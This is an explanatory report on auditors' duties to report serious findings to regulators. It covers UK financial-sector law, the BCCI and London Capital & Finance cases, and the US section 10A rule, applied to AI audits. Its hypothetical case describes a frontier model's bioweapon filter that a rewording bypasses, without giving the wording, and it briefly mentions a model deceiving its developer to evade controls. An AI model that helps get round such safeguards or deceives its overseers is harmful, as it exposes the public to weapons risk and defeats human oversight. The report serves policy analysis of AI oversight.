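# Duties of Auditors to Report Serious Findings Directly to Regulators

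## What does it mean for an auditor to report directly to a regulator?

A company that hires an outside auditor to check its accounts, safety practices or compliance with the law expects what the auditor learns to stay private. In some fields, however, the law requires an auditor who finds a serious enough problem to tell a public authority, whether or not the client agrees. Auditors of banks in the United Kingdom and of public companies in the United States have such duties. In 2026, US states began to write audits of artificial intelligence (AI) into law, which raises the question of whether AI auditors should have a similar duty.

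Suppose that a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, tells the public that a filter stops its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It hires an audit firm to examine its safety practices. The auditors find that a simple rewording gets a request past the filter nearly every time, and internal messages show that the developer's engineers have known this for two months. The auditors ask the developer to repair the filter or at least disclose the failure, and it refuses both. Nobody has been harmed yet. The audit contract forbids the auditors to tell anyone outside the company. This report calls this example the failed-filter case.

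### What the auditor sees and why it keeps quiet

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. For audits of frontier developers, the paper also requires deep and secure access to non-public information. An AI auditor is therefore an independent outside person or firm that uses such access to examine an AI system or its developer's safety and security practices.

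In finance, and so far in AI, the client usually chooses and pays its auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes auditors whom an AI developer selects or pays from the developer's own staff and from parties independent of it, such as a government body or an auditor whom the state appoints. Illinois, the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, lets the client choose and pay. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, the developer hires an audit firm each year. The developer may not make the fee depend on the findings, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, but the firm still needs the developer's goodwill if it wants next year's work.

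Confidentiality is the auditor's promise not to pass on what the client shows it. A developer has good reasons to insist on this promise. Its model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves) and training methods are very valuable to competitors, and details of its security would help thieves. The Illinois bill therefore lets developers restrict note-taking, make auditors read documents on the premises and impose confidentiality requirements. Secrecy can also protect the public. In the failed-filter case, an attacker could use the wording that defeats the filter, so a careful auditor would not publish it even if the contract allowed it. This is a much weaker reason not to tell an authority that can keep the wording secret.

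The promise matters because the auditor knows things that hardly anyone else outside the company can know. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. An evaluator with that access might well discover that the filter fails, but could not read the engineers' messages or learn that management had decided to leave the fault alone. Developers also run some systems only internally, and they withhold details of how people might misuse a model to avoid helping anyone do so. A regulator that doesn't inspect for itself depends largely on what the developer chooses or is required to send.

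### Four neighbouring arrangements

People often confuse the auditor's duty with one of four other things. The Illinois statute contains all four, so it is a convenient example for telling them apart.

The Illinois law requires developers to report their own incidents. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company that made the mistake also decides whether it counts as an incident. The engrossed text defines incidents narrowly, requiring actual harm except when a model deceives its own developer to get round its controls, so the failed filter would not count as an incident until someone was hurt.

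Direct reporting also differs from routine delivery of the audit report. In Illinois, the auditor gives its annual report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The state therefore receives the finding from the developer, after the audit is over. The Financial Reporting Council, which sets UK auditing standards, makes the same distinction in its draft standard *Proposed ISA (UK) 270* (2026), based on the work the auditor must do. For a routine report on a set subject, the auditor must do enough work to form an opinion on that subject. The duty to report covers any serious matter that comes to the auditor's attention during the audit, but does not require the auditor to look for such matters. An auditor who had nothing to report because it never tested the filter would not breach this duty.

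Whistleblowers act as individuals. Illinois forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees with safety responsibilities who disclose violations of the Act, but the employee must still decide whether to report and bear most of the personal risk. A duty on auditors binds the firm, so its staff can report as part of their job. The two can overlap. In the UK, employment law would protect a junior member of an audit team who went to an authority alone, though the Financial Reporting Council expects that person to normally use the firm's own procedures.

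Finally, published findings reach everybody, so they have to leave some things out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with a right to publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic would keep the power to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards doubted that this distinction would hold and called redaction "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A confidential report to an authority avoids part of this dispute because the authority can receive the dangerous details, but the public may never learn that anyone raised the alarm.

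### The parts of a duty

Laws that impose a duty to report differ a good deal, but seven questions bring out most of the differences.

| Part | What the law has to settle | The failed-filter case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which kinds of finding count | A duty that covers only breaches of law misses the case if no law requires a working filter. A duty that covers danger to the public catches it. |
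| Threshold | How sure the auditor must be, and how serious the matter | A few successful tests may be enough, or the auditor may have to show that a real attacker would gain from the failure. |
| Recipient | Which authority gets the report | One agency may have the power to order a repair. Another may only be able to file the letter. |
| Deadline | How long the auditor has, and from what moment | The clock can start at the first suspicious test or at the end of the investigation. |
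| Client first | Whether the client hears of the report beforehand and gets time to act | The developer already knows and has refused, so more time may achieve little. |
| Good-faith protection | Whether an honest report can breach confidentiality or expose the auditor to a lawsuit | The auditor may turn out to be wrong, for instance because a further safeguard catches what the filter misses. |
| Penalty for silence | What happens to an auditor who should have reported and did not | The consequence might be a fine, the loss of a licence or nothing at all. |

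A short deadline makes little sense if the auditor must be nearly certain before reporting, because the auditor would spend the time gathering proof. The UK draft therefore requires only reasonable cause to believe that a matter is reportable. The auditor may report before working out the full implications, and on less evidence than an opinion on the accounts would need. The threshold is harder to choose for AI. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the tester intends to measure. A developer will therefore often have a reasonable argument that a bad result reflects a bad test.

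An auditor in a new field can also choose the wrong recipient. Under the UK draft, an auditor who can find no obvious authority for a matter reports to the body that regulates auditors. AI auditing has no established equivalent of that body. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an "auditor of auditors", but their proposal covers audit quality, not the handling of urgent warnings.

Under the UK draft, the auditor usually discusses the matter with management and seeks its agreement before reporting to the authority. If the matter casts doubt on management's own integrity or competence, however, the auditor must go to the authority without warning. Some laws on other subjects go further and make it an offence to warn the client, known as tipping off. The failed-filter case falls partly under both the rule and the exception, because the auditor has already raised the problem with the developer,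 as it normally should, but the developer's answer now casts doubt on its own integrity.

### A right and a duty

A right to report allows an auditor to inform the authority without breaching confidentiality, while a duty requires the auditor to do so. UK auditors of financial firms have both. The title of the standard now in force, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 250 Section B* (2025), refers to the auditor's "statutory right and duty to report". An auditor with neither has to break its contract to report, and hope that a court will excuse the breach. UK common law may excuse it in rare circumstances, where someone is endangering public health or safety, but the auditor finds out whether it was entitled to report only after doing so.

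A right to report removes that legal danger but leaves the commercial one. When the developer learns that its auditor is thinking of reporting the failed filter, both sides know that the law allows the auditor to stay silent. Reporting would be the auditor's own choice, so the developer can press it not to report. It can hint that it will hire another firm next year, promise a repair in the spring, or produce an expert who thinks the failure is trivial. Other developers will also hear about a report, and some will prefer a firm that has never made one. Under a duty to report, the auditor can reply that it has no choice and that any competitor would have had to do the same.

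This argument rests on incentives, and the evidence for it is indirect. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point to a clear record in other fields of auditors being compromised because the company they audited had selected, paid or employed them. They also describe companies that use non-disclosure agreements to control whether anyone hears of a finding. Stein and colleagues conclude from earlier research that private auditors do poor work when they have a conflict of interest with the client. Neither work compares auditors who are allowed to report with auditors who are required to.

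A duty to report does not end the pressure on the auditor. The auditor still has to judge whether a finding meets the threshold for reporting, and the client can argue that the tests were unrealistic, the danger is remote, or a repair is on its way. If nobody punishes auditors for staying silent, a duty may work much like a right, leaving them to choose whether to report.

Professional standards can also narrow the gap by turning a right to report into almost a duty. Under the UK draft, an auditor who has only a statutory right to report, but who judges that the authority ought to know, first tells the client so. If the client can't show within a reasonable period that it has informed the authority, the auditor makes the report. An auditor under a full duty must report even if the client or somebody else has already done so.

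### AI audits in 2026

Statutory audits of accounts are well established. The law requires them, auditors follow common standards and give an opinion on the same kind of document each year, and a public body oversees the quality of their work. Audits of frontier developers have little of this. Brundage and colleagues judged that, at the end of 2025, auditing with deep access was not yet a regular practice. Assessments were voluntary, one-off and done under confidential contracts, each with its own terms, and developers had much influence over their timing, scope and publication. Governments have since begun to formalise these audits. The Illinois audits start in 2028, and California has passed laws to develop standards for AI auditors and bar unregistered ones, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Six companies, including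 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work.

An accountant also checks a company's figures against rules that someone else wrote, whereas the Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out. An auditor who saw a safety filter fail would still have to check whether the framework had promised a working one.

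## How does the duty on auditors of UK banks and financial firms work?

Bank auditors in the UK gained a right to report to the supervisor in 1987. An international bank later collapsed in a huge fraud, and its auditors turned out to have known more than they had plainly told the supervisor. Parliament then turned the right into a duty in 1994. The UK has therefore tried both a right and a duty in the same industry, but a single collapse is weak evidence for choosing between them.

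### From a right to a duty

The right to report came out of an earlier and smaller failure, the collapse of Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984. The Bank of England, which then supervised banks, bought it for £1 and took on its liabilities. According to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Auditors* (2011), both the Bank of England and the auditors, Arthur Young, had done their jobs badly, and Arthur Young later paid a substantial sum to settle a negligence claim. In 1985, a committee under the Bank's Governor proposed that supervisors and auditors should talk regularly and that Parliament should remove the confidentiality rules that hindered this. Many auditors feared that talking to the supervisor would breach their duty to the client, and the law also appeared to forbid the supervisor from telling auditors anything.

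Under section 47 of the *Banking Act 1987*, an auditor who gave the Bank of England information or an opinion in good faith broke no duty by doing so, whether or not the Bank had asked for it. This protection applied only if the auditor had learnt of the matter as auditor and it was relevant to the Bank's functions. If the Treasury thought that the accountancy bodies lacked satisfactory rules on when to report, it could make regulations requiring auditors to report in specified circumstances. Until 1994, the profession's own guidance, rather than regulations, set out when auditors should report.

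The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) tested this arrangement. It had opened its first London branch in 1972, and no single supervisor could see the whole of its international structure. In June 1991 its auditors, Price Waterhouse, gave the Bank of England a report that revealed what ministers called the largest fraud in banking history, and the Bank of England closed BCCI that summer. The government asked Lord Justice Bingham to investigate how the authorities had supervised BCCI.

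Hansard (1992), the official record of parliamentary debates, contains the government's summary of Bingham's findings. The June report had surprised the Bank, and Bingham thought it should not have. Price Waterhouse could have told the Bank about each element of the fraud, plainly and fully, as it emerged. BCCI's majority shareholders had also held back facts they knew. But the Bank had received some warnings, failed to grasp their significance and not followed its leads vigorously enough.

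Price Waterhouse had a right to report throughout BCCI's last years, so the case suggests that a right can produce late and vague warnings. It is much weaker evidence that a duty would have saved BCCI's depositors, because the supervisor failed to act on some of the information it did receive, and a duty on auditors would not correct that. Bingham's terms of reference also did not include judging the auditors' work. Lord Peston, speaking for the opposition, disliked the attempt to shift the burden on to Price Waterhouse and complained that the Bank of England had sat waiting for something to come to it.

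Bingham recommended that the right become a statutory duty. Parliament's Treasury and Civil Service Committee had reached the same view. It thought the permissive rule had worked well, but wanted to leave the auditor, the client and the regulator in no doubt about the auditor's obligation. The government accepted the recommendation for banks and extended it to building societies, investment firms, insurers and friendly societies (mutual savings and insurance associations).

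Lord Henley, who presented the regulations to the House of Lords in February 1994, gave two reasons for extending the duty beyond banks. The existing laws for the different industries were very similar, and ministers would struggle to defend leaving insurers out if a fraud followed that the duty might have prevented. Firms in different sectors were also starting to compete with each other, so they should face the same rules. He said the government did not intend the duty to make auditors look for fraud, add to the cost of auditing honest firms, or fundamentally change the auditor's relationship with the client. He also said that auditors had to be able to keep their clients' trust for the duty to work (Hansard, 1994).

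Nobody in that debate opposed the duty, but Lord Eatwell thought the regulations did too little and called them "a minimalist response". He pointed out that auditors of local councils already had a duty to seek out wrongdoing and waste, and that an independent body, the Audit Commission, appointed them. Company directors, by contrast, effectively chose their own auditors, and often bought tax advice and consultancy from the same firm. Eatwell wanted an independent body to appoint company auditors too. He also proposed that accountants accept a duty to look for fraud in return for the limit on legal liability they had been asking for.

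Henley answered that councils spend public money while banks and insurers handle private money, and that shareholders were free to use their power to appoint auditors. This answer is weak for banks, because depositors, whom the supervisor is there to protect, have no vote on the auditor. The government's choice nevertheless shaped the UK duty for the next three decades, and the client still hires the auditor, who need not search for wrongdoing.

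Eatwell also asked what counts as information an auditor learns "in his capacity as auditor". Large accountancy firms work for many companies, and one team may hold information that would alarm another team. Henley replied that the new auditing standard would not oblige auditors to report confidential information from the firm's work for a different client, but that auditors who became aware of such information would normally make further inquiries of their own. An AI audit firm that works for several competing developers would face the same problem.

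The European Community also responded to BCCI, adopting Directive 95/26/EC in 1995. The directive required member states to make the auditors of banks, insurers, investment firms and some investment funds promptly report any fact that could amount to a serious breach of the rules governing the firm, threaten the firm's continued functioning, or lead the auditor to refuse or qualify its opinion on the accounts. Article 12 of the EU's 2014 regulation on statutory audit now requires auditors of all "public-interest entities", which include listed companies as well as banks and insurers, to report on almost the same grounds. It also requires the supervisors of banks and insurers to maintain an effective dialogue with the auditors.

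### The current rule, step by step

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* replaced the separate laws for each industry and contains both the right and the duty to report. An auditor may have to report to any of three authorities: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets; the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks that banks and insurers are financially sound; or the Bank of England itself, for certain institutions on which markets depend.

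Section 342 lets auditors give a regulator information or an opinion without breaching any duty, if they act in good faith and reasonably believe that it is relevant to the regulator's functions. This protection applies even if the auditor is wrong, and it covers volunteered information as well as answers to questions. The section also allows the Treasury to prescribe circumstances in which auditors must report. The section applies to anyone who "is, or has been" an auditor of the firm, so resigning does not end the obligation.

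Section 343 extends the right and the duty to report to auditors of companies with close links to the regulated firm, such as its parent or a subsidiary. Section 344 requires an auditor who resigns or loses the job to notify the regulator and state whether anything connected with the departure deserves its attention. If an auditor fails to report, section 345 allows the FCA to impose a fine of any amount it considers appropriate, publish a statement about the failure, or disqualify the auditor from working for some or all regulated firms.

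Regulation 2 of *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* lists the five circumstances. Only the first two require the auditor to consider how much the matter would interest the regulator.

| Subject | What sets off the duty | Must the auditor judge whether it may be significant to the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of requirements | The auditor reasonably believes that the firm has broken, or may have broken, a requirement attached to its authorisation or its regulated business, or one whose breach is a crime that the regulator can prosecute. | Yes |
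| Fitness to be authorised | The auditor reasonably believes that the matter may bear on whether the firm meets, and will go on meeting, the minimum conditions for its licence. | Yes |
| Survival | The auditor reasonably believes that the firm is not a going concern (a business able to carry on), or may not be, or may cease to be. | No |
| Accounts | The auditor cannot state that the accounts comply with the law or, where this applies, give a true and fair view. | No |
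| Records and explanations | The auditor has to disclose certain failings in its audit report, such as inadequate accounting records or a failure to obtain necessary information. | No |

The auditor needs little judgement to apply the last two rows, because it has already reached a formal conclusion for another purpose. Reports under these rows also come late, since an auditor usually settles its opinion at the end of the audit. An early warning will normally have to come under one of the first three rows.

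The wording of the first circumstance sets a low threshold. The auditor need only reasonably believe that there "may be or may have been" a breach, and that the breach "may be of material significance" to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, stresses in *Auditors’ obligations to report to the FCA* (2024) that the auditor does not have to prove the breach.

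The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) against the accountancy firm PwC, the leading example of the duty's enforcement, sets suspicion as the minimum for reporting. An auditor has to report only after coming to suspect the particular client of fraud. Auditing standards tell auditors to approach every client with professional scepticism, which means staying open to the possibility of fraud. If that openness counted as a belief, auditors would have to report every client.

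Material significance is harder to define. An older edition of the Financial Reporting Council's auditing standard treats a matter as materially significant if its nature or possible financial impact makes it likely, by itself, to require investigation by the regulator. PwC told the FCA that it had understood the phrase more broadly, as covering anything that could influence the regulator's view of whether a firm was following its rules. Suspected fraud by management would meet both definitions, but a bank that files a minor return late several times might meet only PwC's.

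The duty to report a "breach of requirements" also covers more than the phrase suggests, because some of the requirements are very general. The FCA's first principle for businesses is that a firm must conduct its business with integrity. Another rule requires adequate procedures to prevent the firm from being used for financial crime, and a firm must be "fit and proper" to keep its licence. An auditor who doubts the honesty of a firm's managers therefore doesn't need to identify the precise rule they have broken. Frontier developers hold no comparable licence, so the same wording would refer to far fewer requirements in the failed-filter case.

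The auditing standard ISA (UK) 250 Section B turns these provisions into instructions for the audit team. Besides the rules on talking to management first, the 2016 edition covers two situations that call for prompt reporting. If someone has prevented the auditor from obtaining the evidence it would reasonably expect about a possible breach, the auditor should normally report as soon as practicable, so missing evidence is a reason to report rather than wait. Under the standard, speed is also "essential" once the auditor has lost confidence in the integrity of those in charge.

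Under the Act, an auditor who reports to the regulator about a bank or an investment firm must tell the firm's management body at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to. This is weaker than client-first reporting because management has no guaranteed time to put things right. Suspicion that the managers are dishonest would presumably be a compelling reason not to tell them, and the law against tipping off may forbid it anyway.

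Parliament has scheduled the 2001 Regulations for removal as part of a long list of rules, many derived from EU law, that the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to revoke in stages. The revocation does not appear to have taken effect. The official text of the 2001 Regulations showed them in force in July 2024, and ICAEW was telling auditors to follow them that November. Two sets of commencement regulations in June 2026 dealt with other subjects. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 (Commencement No. 14) Regulations 2026* removed rules on short selling, and Regulation Tomorrow's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 (Commencement No. 15)* (2026) reports that the next set concerned bank capital. Other sets in 2025 and 2026 removed further parts of the list, so it is not certain that the 2001 Regulations are still in force.

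What replaces the 2001 Regulations will matter more than when they are revoked, because section 342 creates a duty only in circumstances that regulations prescribe. If the Treasury revoked them and put nothing in their place, auditors would have a right to report under the Act but no duty to do so, much as in 1987. Auditors of banks and insurers would still have a separate obligation under the PRA's rulebook. The 2023 Act allows the Treasury to restate revoked rules in new regulations, which would avoid the gap.

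### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) raised money by selling minibonds, which are non-transferable bonds that the issuer sells directly to small investors. It was supposed to lend the money to companies. PwC, formed in a 1998 merger involving Price Waterhouse, agreed to audit LCF's accounts for the year to 30 April 2016. PwC expected a simple job lasting about two weeks.

The FCA's notice describes the audit using PwC's internal messages. On 8 September 2016, the day PwC formally became LCF's auditor, the team had already written in its planning notes that LCF's behaviour raised the question of whether there was "something wrong". Later that day the team noticed that payments from two supposedly separate borrowers had come from the same bank account. One member wrote that if there was "something funny going on", they should keep it strictly confidential for the moment.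 Another told a senior colleague that things had become "exponentially worse" and that PwC might have to resign. LCF had still not handed over bank statements, signed loan agreements, accounts of the companies it had lent to or independent valuations of the property securing the loans.

On 9 September senior staff in PwC's risk management department were discussing "a problematic situation with numerous concerns". On 12 September the department referred the team to PwC's lawyers, and the next day the team asked them to check an email to LCF listing the missing documents. The team worried that the email might later look like tipping off if LCF proved to be involved in fraud.

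The team met LCF on 14 September, and the meeting raised more questions than it answered. LCF denied knowing about certain directorships until the auditors produced evidence of them from public sources. A senior person who controlled LCF's daily business had been aggressive towards the auditors. LCF promised to supply everything outstanding by 20 September but was pressing the auditors to finish by 16 September.

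Much was still missing on 20 September. PwC's money-laundering unit told the team to file an internal suspicious activity report within three working days, unless it was waiting for information that might resolve the matter. The team filed the report that day without waiting. The unit was responsible for deciding whether to pass such reports to the National Crime Agency, the police body that receives them. This duty was separate from the duty to report to the FCA, and carrying it out did not inform the FCA.

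On 27 September the team changed or abandoned several audit tests because LCF had not supplied the evidence for them. By 3 October the team believed it had enough evidence to sign. PwC's lawyers and risk managers called an urgent meeting the next day. LCF supplied more evidence, and an independent PwC auditor reviewed the file on 8 and 9 October. On 10 October PwC signed a clean opinion on the accounts. The audit had taken about six weeks, and nobody at PwC had told the FCA about the suspicion during that time.

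PwC's duty to report arose when it formed a reasonable belief that LCF might be involved in fraud, which the FCA placed at 8 September, or 13 September at the latest. From then on PwC had to report promptly. The rules did not require it to investigate until it was certain, or allow it to wait and see whether the suspicion went away. PwC looked into its doubts, obtained more evidence and was eventually satisfied. The FCA did not decide whether PwC had really stopped suspecting LCF by 10 October, because in its view a later change of mind could not undo an obligation that PwC had already failed to meet.

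The wording of regulation 2 supports this reading, since it covers matters of which the auditor "has, or had, become aware" and breaches that may have happened. The reading also makes practical sense, because much of the evidence that could reassure an auditor comes from the client. If reassurance cancelled the duty, a dishonest firm could keep its auditor silent until the opinion was signed by producing its paperwork slowly. The regulator also has sources that the auditor lacks, such as customer complaints and reports about connected firms, and may recognise a pattern in facts that one auditor has explained away.

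This reading can lead auditors to report honest clients. A firm that is only chaotic can lose documents and have a bad-tempered chief executive, and the FCA accepts that such problems are not uncommon in audits. An auditor who becomes suspicious in the first week would have to report the client, even if an innocent explanation emerged in the third. The FCA decided the case through its settlement procedure, so no tribunal has ruled on when suspicion must be reported. This was not a very close case, though. PwC suspected enough to file a money-laundering report, and it would be hard to argue that the same facts justified that report but not one to the FCA.

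In August 2024 the FCA fined PwC £15 million for failing to report. It found that the failure was negligent, not reckless or deliberate, and that PwC had gained little or nothing from it. According to the FCA's notice, PwC had understood what regulation 2 required. The Financial Reporting Council separately fined PwC £7 million for the quality of the audit. A 30 per cent discount reduced this to £4.9 million, about a third of the FCA's fine.

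The timing explains why the failure mattered.

| Date | Minibonds LCF had issued, by face value |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2016, the date of the accounts that PwC audited | £9.95 million |
| About 30 April 2017 | about £63 million |
| 30 January 2019, when LCF went into administration | £237.2 million |

LCF issued roughly £174 million of its bonds more than six months after PwC signed the accounts. By the end, 11,625 people held LCF bonds. LCF's borrowers could not repay their loans, and the Serious Fraud Office opened criminal investigations. The financial industry's compensation scheme had paid out £57.6 million by April 2021, and the government paid another £115 million.

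A report in September 2016 would have reached the FCA while LCF was still small, but it is uncertain what the FCA would have done with it. The report would have carried more weight than a letter from a member of the public, because the auditor had seen inside the company and had asked for the bank statements. But Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge who led an independent investigation into the FCA's conduct, concluded in 2020 that the FCA had failed to supervise LCF effectively and had not acted properly on warnings from other people. The FCA did not order LCF to withdraw its promotional material until December 2018. It does not hold PwC directly responsible for investors' losses.

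ICAEW describes the fine as the first sanction that the FCA had imposed on an audit firm for failing to report. By then the duty was thirty years old and the FCA had existed for eleven years. One case in that time could mean that auditors nearly always comply, or that failures to report are rarely discovered. The LCF case suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The FCA could prove what PwC had suspected because LCF collapsed and PwC's staff had put their doubts in writing. If either had not happened, the breach might never have surfaced.

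### How contact with supervisors faded before 2008

PwC's audit team suspected its client but failed to report its suspicions to the regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the problem was more that the auditors of the large banks and their supervisor had almost stopped talking to each other, although the duty to report was in force throughout.

After the Banking Act 1987, supervisors met banks' auditors regularly, and the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee said these meetings had worked well. In 1997 the government moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which later admitted that the practice had gradually died out. The committee obtained figures for Northern Rock, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland, all of which taxpayers had to rescue. In 2006 the FSA did not meet the auditors of Northern Rock or HBOS, and met those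 of Royal Bank of Scotland once. In 2007 it met each bank's auditors once. Even in 2008 the committee counted only two meetings with the auditors of Northern Rock and HBOS, and none with those of Royal Bank of Scotland.

The FSA had also made much less use of skilled persons' reports, which a regulator can require a firm to commission from outside reviewers. The Bank of England thought this had done further damage, because those reports used to bring auditors and supervisors together. The committee called the lack of meetings "a dereliction of duty by both auditors and regulators".

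Private contact with regulators is especially important for banks. If an auditor announces that a bank may not survive, depositors rush to withdraw their money, which can cause the bank to fail. Auditors are therefore reluctant to qualify a bank's accounts, and a confidential conversation may be the only warning they can give without doing harm.

PwC used the confidential route when the crisis arrived, telling the FSA on 11 September 2007 that it had concerns about whether Northern Rock was a going concern. Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency support two days later. This was the kind of report that regulation 2 requires, but it came too late for the FSA to do much except prepare for the rescue. Northern Rock's share of net mortgage lending in the UK had risen from 11.2 per cent in 2004 to 18.9 per cent in the first half of 2007, and the committee was astonished that PwC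 had not taken this growth as a warning. However, fast growth does not in itself breach the rules, so an auditor who saw no problem with it had nothing to report.

This limits what we can conclude from the meeting counts. The committee did not know how senior or how detailed the few meetings had been, and it received no evidence that the large audit firms had been worried about their banks' 2006 accounts. It concluded that the auditors were either "culpably unaware" of the mounting dangers or aware of them and silent. A stronger duty to report would help only if auditors knew of the dangers. Regular meetings might have helped in either case, because a supervisor watching the whole industry could have asked about risky funding that one bank's auditor had come to regard as normal.

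The Bank of England and the FSA proposed a code of practice for contact between auditors and supervisors, and the FSA published a draft in February 2011. The committee welcomed it but thought a code was too weak after ten years of what it called "regrettable backsliding". It recommended a statutory obligation, perhaps in the form of quarterly meetings between the supervisor and the auditor of each bank whose failure could endanger the financial system. Either side would also have to call an extra meeting if important information emerged between the regular ones.

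The FCA took over part of the FSA's work in 2013 and adopted its own code. The duty to report is the first principle in the FCA's *Finalised guidance 13/3*, under which auditors should communicate reportable matters "in a timely and cooperative fashion". The guidance calls for more contact when a firm poses more risk.

In 2015 the PRA proposed that auditors of the biggest UK banks and building societies, as well as meeting it, should send it written reports as part of each year's audit. The requirement followed in 2016. At the PRA's request, the Treasury also brought into force the PRA's power to discipline auditors who break its rules or fail in their duty to report. The FCA already had a power to discipline auditors. Because the annual report covers subjects the PRA wants to know about, it can bring out views that an auditor would not have thought serious enough to volunteer. Auditors must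 still report anything urgent without waiting for the annual report (PRA, 2016).

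## Why does the US rule for public-company auditors produce so few reports?

Auditors of US public companies have had a duty to report certain illegal acts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since 1996, but the SEC receives only about five reports a year. This is largely because the rule does not require auditors to report a company that corrects the problem to their satisfaction. It is much less clear how often auditors should have reported and did not.

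### Where the rule came from

Congress created the duty in December 1995, when it added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act through the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, a law mainly about limiting shareholders' lawsuits. The duty first applied to financial years starting in 1996, and the SEC (1997) then set out the procedure for making reports in Rule 10A-1. People often mistakenly credit the duty to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

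Sarbanes-Oxley left the reporting steps in section 10A as they were. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, it replaced the words "independent public accountant" in that part of the section with "registered public accounting firm", meaning a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the 2002 Act created to oversee auditors. The Act's larger changes to section 10A concern the auditor's independence. It banned auditors from selling their clients services such as bookkeeping, required the lead partner on an audit to rotate after five years, and made a committee of independent directors, the audit committee, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. A manager whose conduct the auditor questions therefore no longer decides, at least formally, whether the auditor keeps the work.

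### From a suspicion to a report

Suppose that an auditor is checking the 2025 accounts of a company that makes medical scanners. It finds several large contracts that the company recorded as December sales, although the hospitals signed them in January. Section 10A would then work like this:

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 February | The auditor learns that an illegal act may have occurred. It must work out whether this is likely and, if so, how the act could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. |
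| Friday 6 February | The auditor decides that someone probably backdated the contracts. It tells management and makes sure that the audit committee knows. |
| Monday 2 March | Management has corrected nothing and the board has not forced it to. The auditor concludes that the false sales have a material effect on the accounts, that the company has failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably force it to depart from its standard opinion or resign. |
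| Tuesday 3 March | The auditor reports these conclusions to the board. |
| Wednesday 4 March | The company must notify the SEC by the end of the day and give the auditor a copy of the notice. |
| Thursday 5 March | If no copy has arrived, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the day. |

The two deadlines at the end of the process are very short, but the law sets no fixed limit on the steps before them. The auditor must tell management "as soon as practicable", and the company then has whatever time the auditor considers reasonable to correct the problem.

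The threshold also rises sharply during the procedure. It starts with information that any law may have been broken, whether or not the breach affects the accounts. The auditor must tell the company about it unless it is clearly inconsequential. But to reach the SEC, the matter must satisfy all three conclusions in the 2 March row. An effect on the accounts is material if it is large enough to matter to an investor. A company could therefore endanger its customers and refuse to stop without triggering a report, if the likely fines were small compared with its profits. In the failed-filter case, even a clear breach of the law would not reach the SEC unless it significantly changed the developer's accounts.

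PwC's suspicions about London Capital & Finance were enough to trigger the UK duty to report. Under the US rule, they would have started this procedure but probably not led to a report, because PwC never reached the conclusions the rule requires.

Under the statute, an auditor who resigns at the last step must still send the report by the same deadline. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) summarises the auditor's options on the final day as resigning or sending the report, which makes them sound like alternatives.

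An auditor that resigns earlier may not have to report to the SEC. If the scanner company's auditor had resigned on 20 February, while the company was still promising to investigate, the auditor would not yet have concluded that the company had failed to act, so the text of section 10A would not have required a report. The company would have had to announce the resignation publicly and disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. An attentive official might have spotted the problem from that announcement, but it is a much weaker signal than a letter describing backdated contracts.

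Under Rule 10A-1, which FindLaw reproduces, the reports go to the SEC's chief accountant. A company that notifies the SEC may attach the auditor's report or summarize it, and may add its own views. The reports are not public and count as investigative records, so freedom of information law protects them as it does the SEC's own case files. This secrecy spares a company a market panic over an accusation that may be wrong, but it also prevents outside researchers from studying who reports what, and how late.

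The statute protects auditors against private lawsuits over anything they state in a report to the SEC under this procedure. Unlike the UK provision, it does not require good faith. Under Rule 10A-1, the protection also applies when the company forwards the auditor's report itself. But it is narrower than the UK protection in that it covers only reports that the last steps of the procedure require. An auditor who wrote to the SEC on 6 February because of a well-founded fear that management would destroy evidence could not rely on it. The UK also gives auditors a broad right to report less serious matters, whereas section 10A requires them to report only the most serious matters and gives them no right to report lesser ones.

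### How many reports the SEC receives

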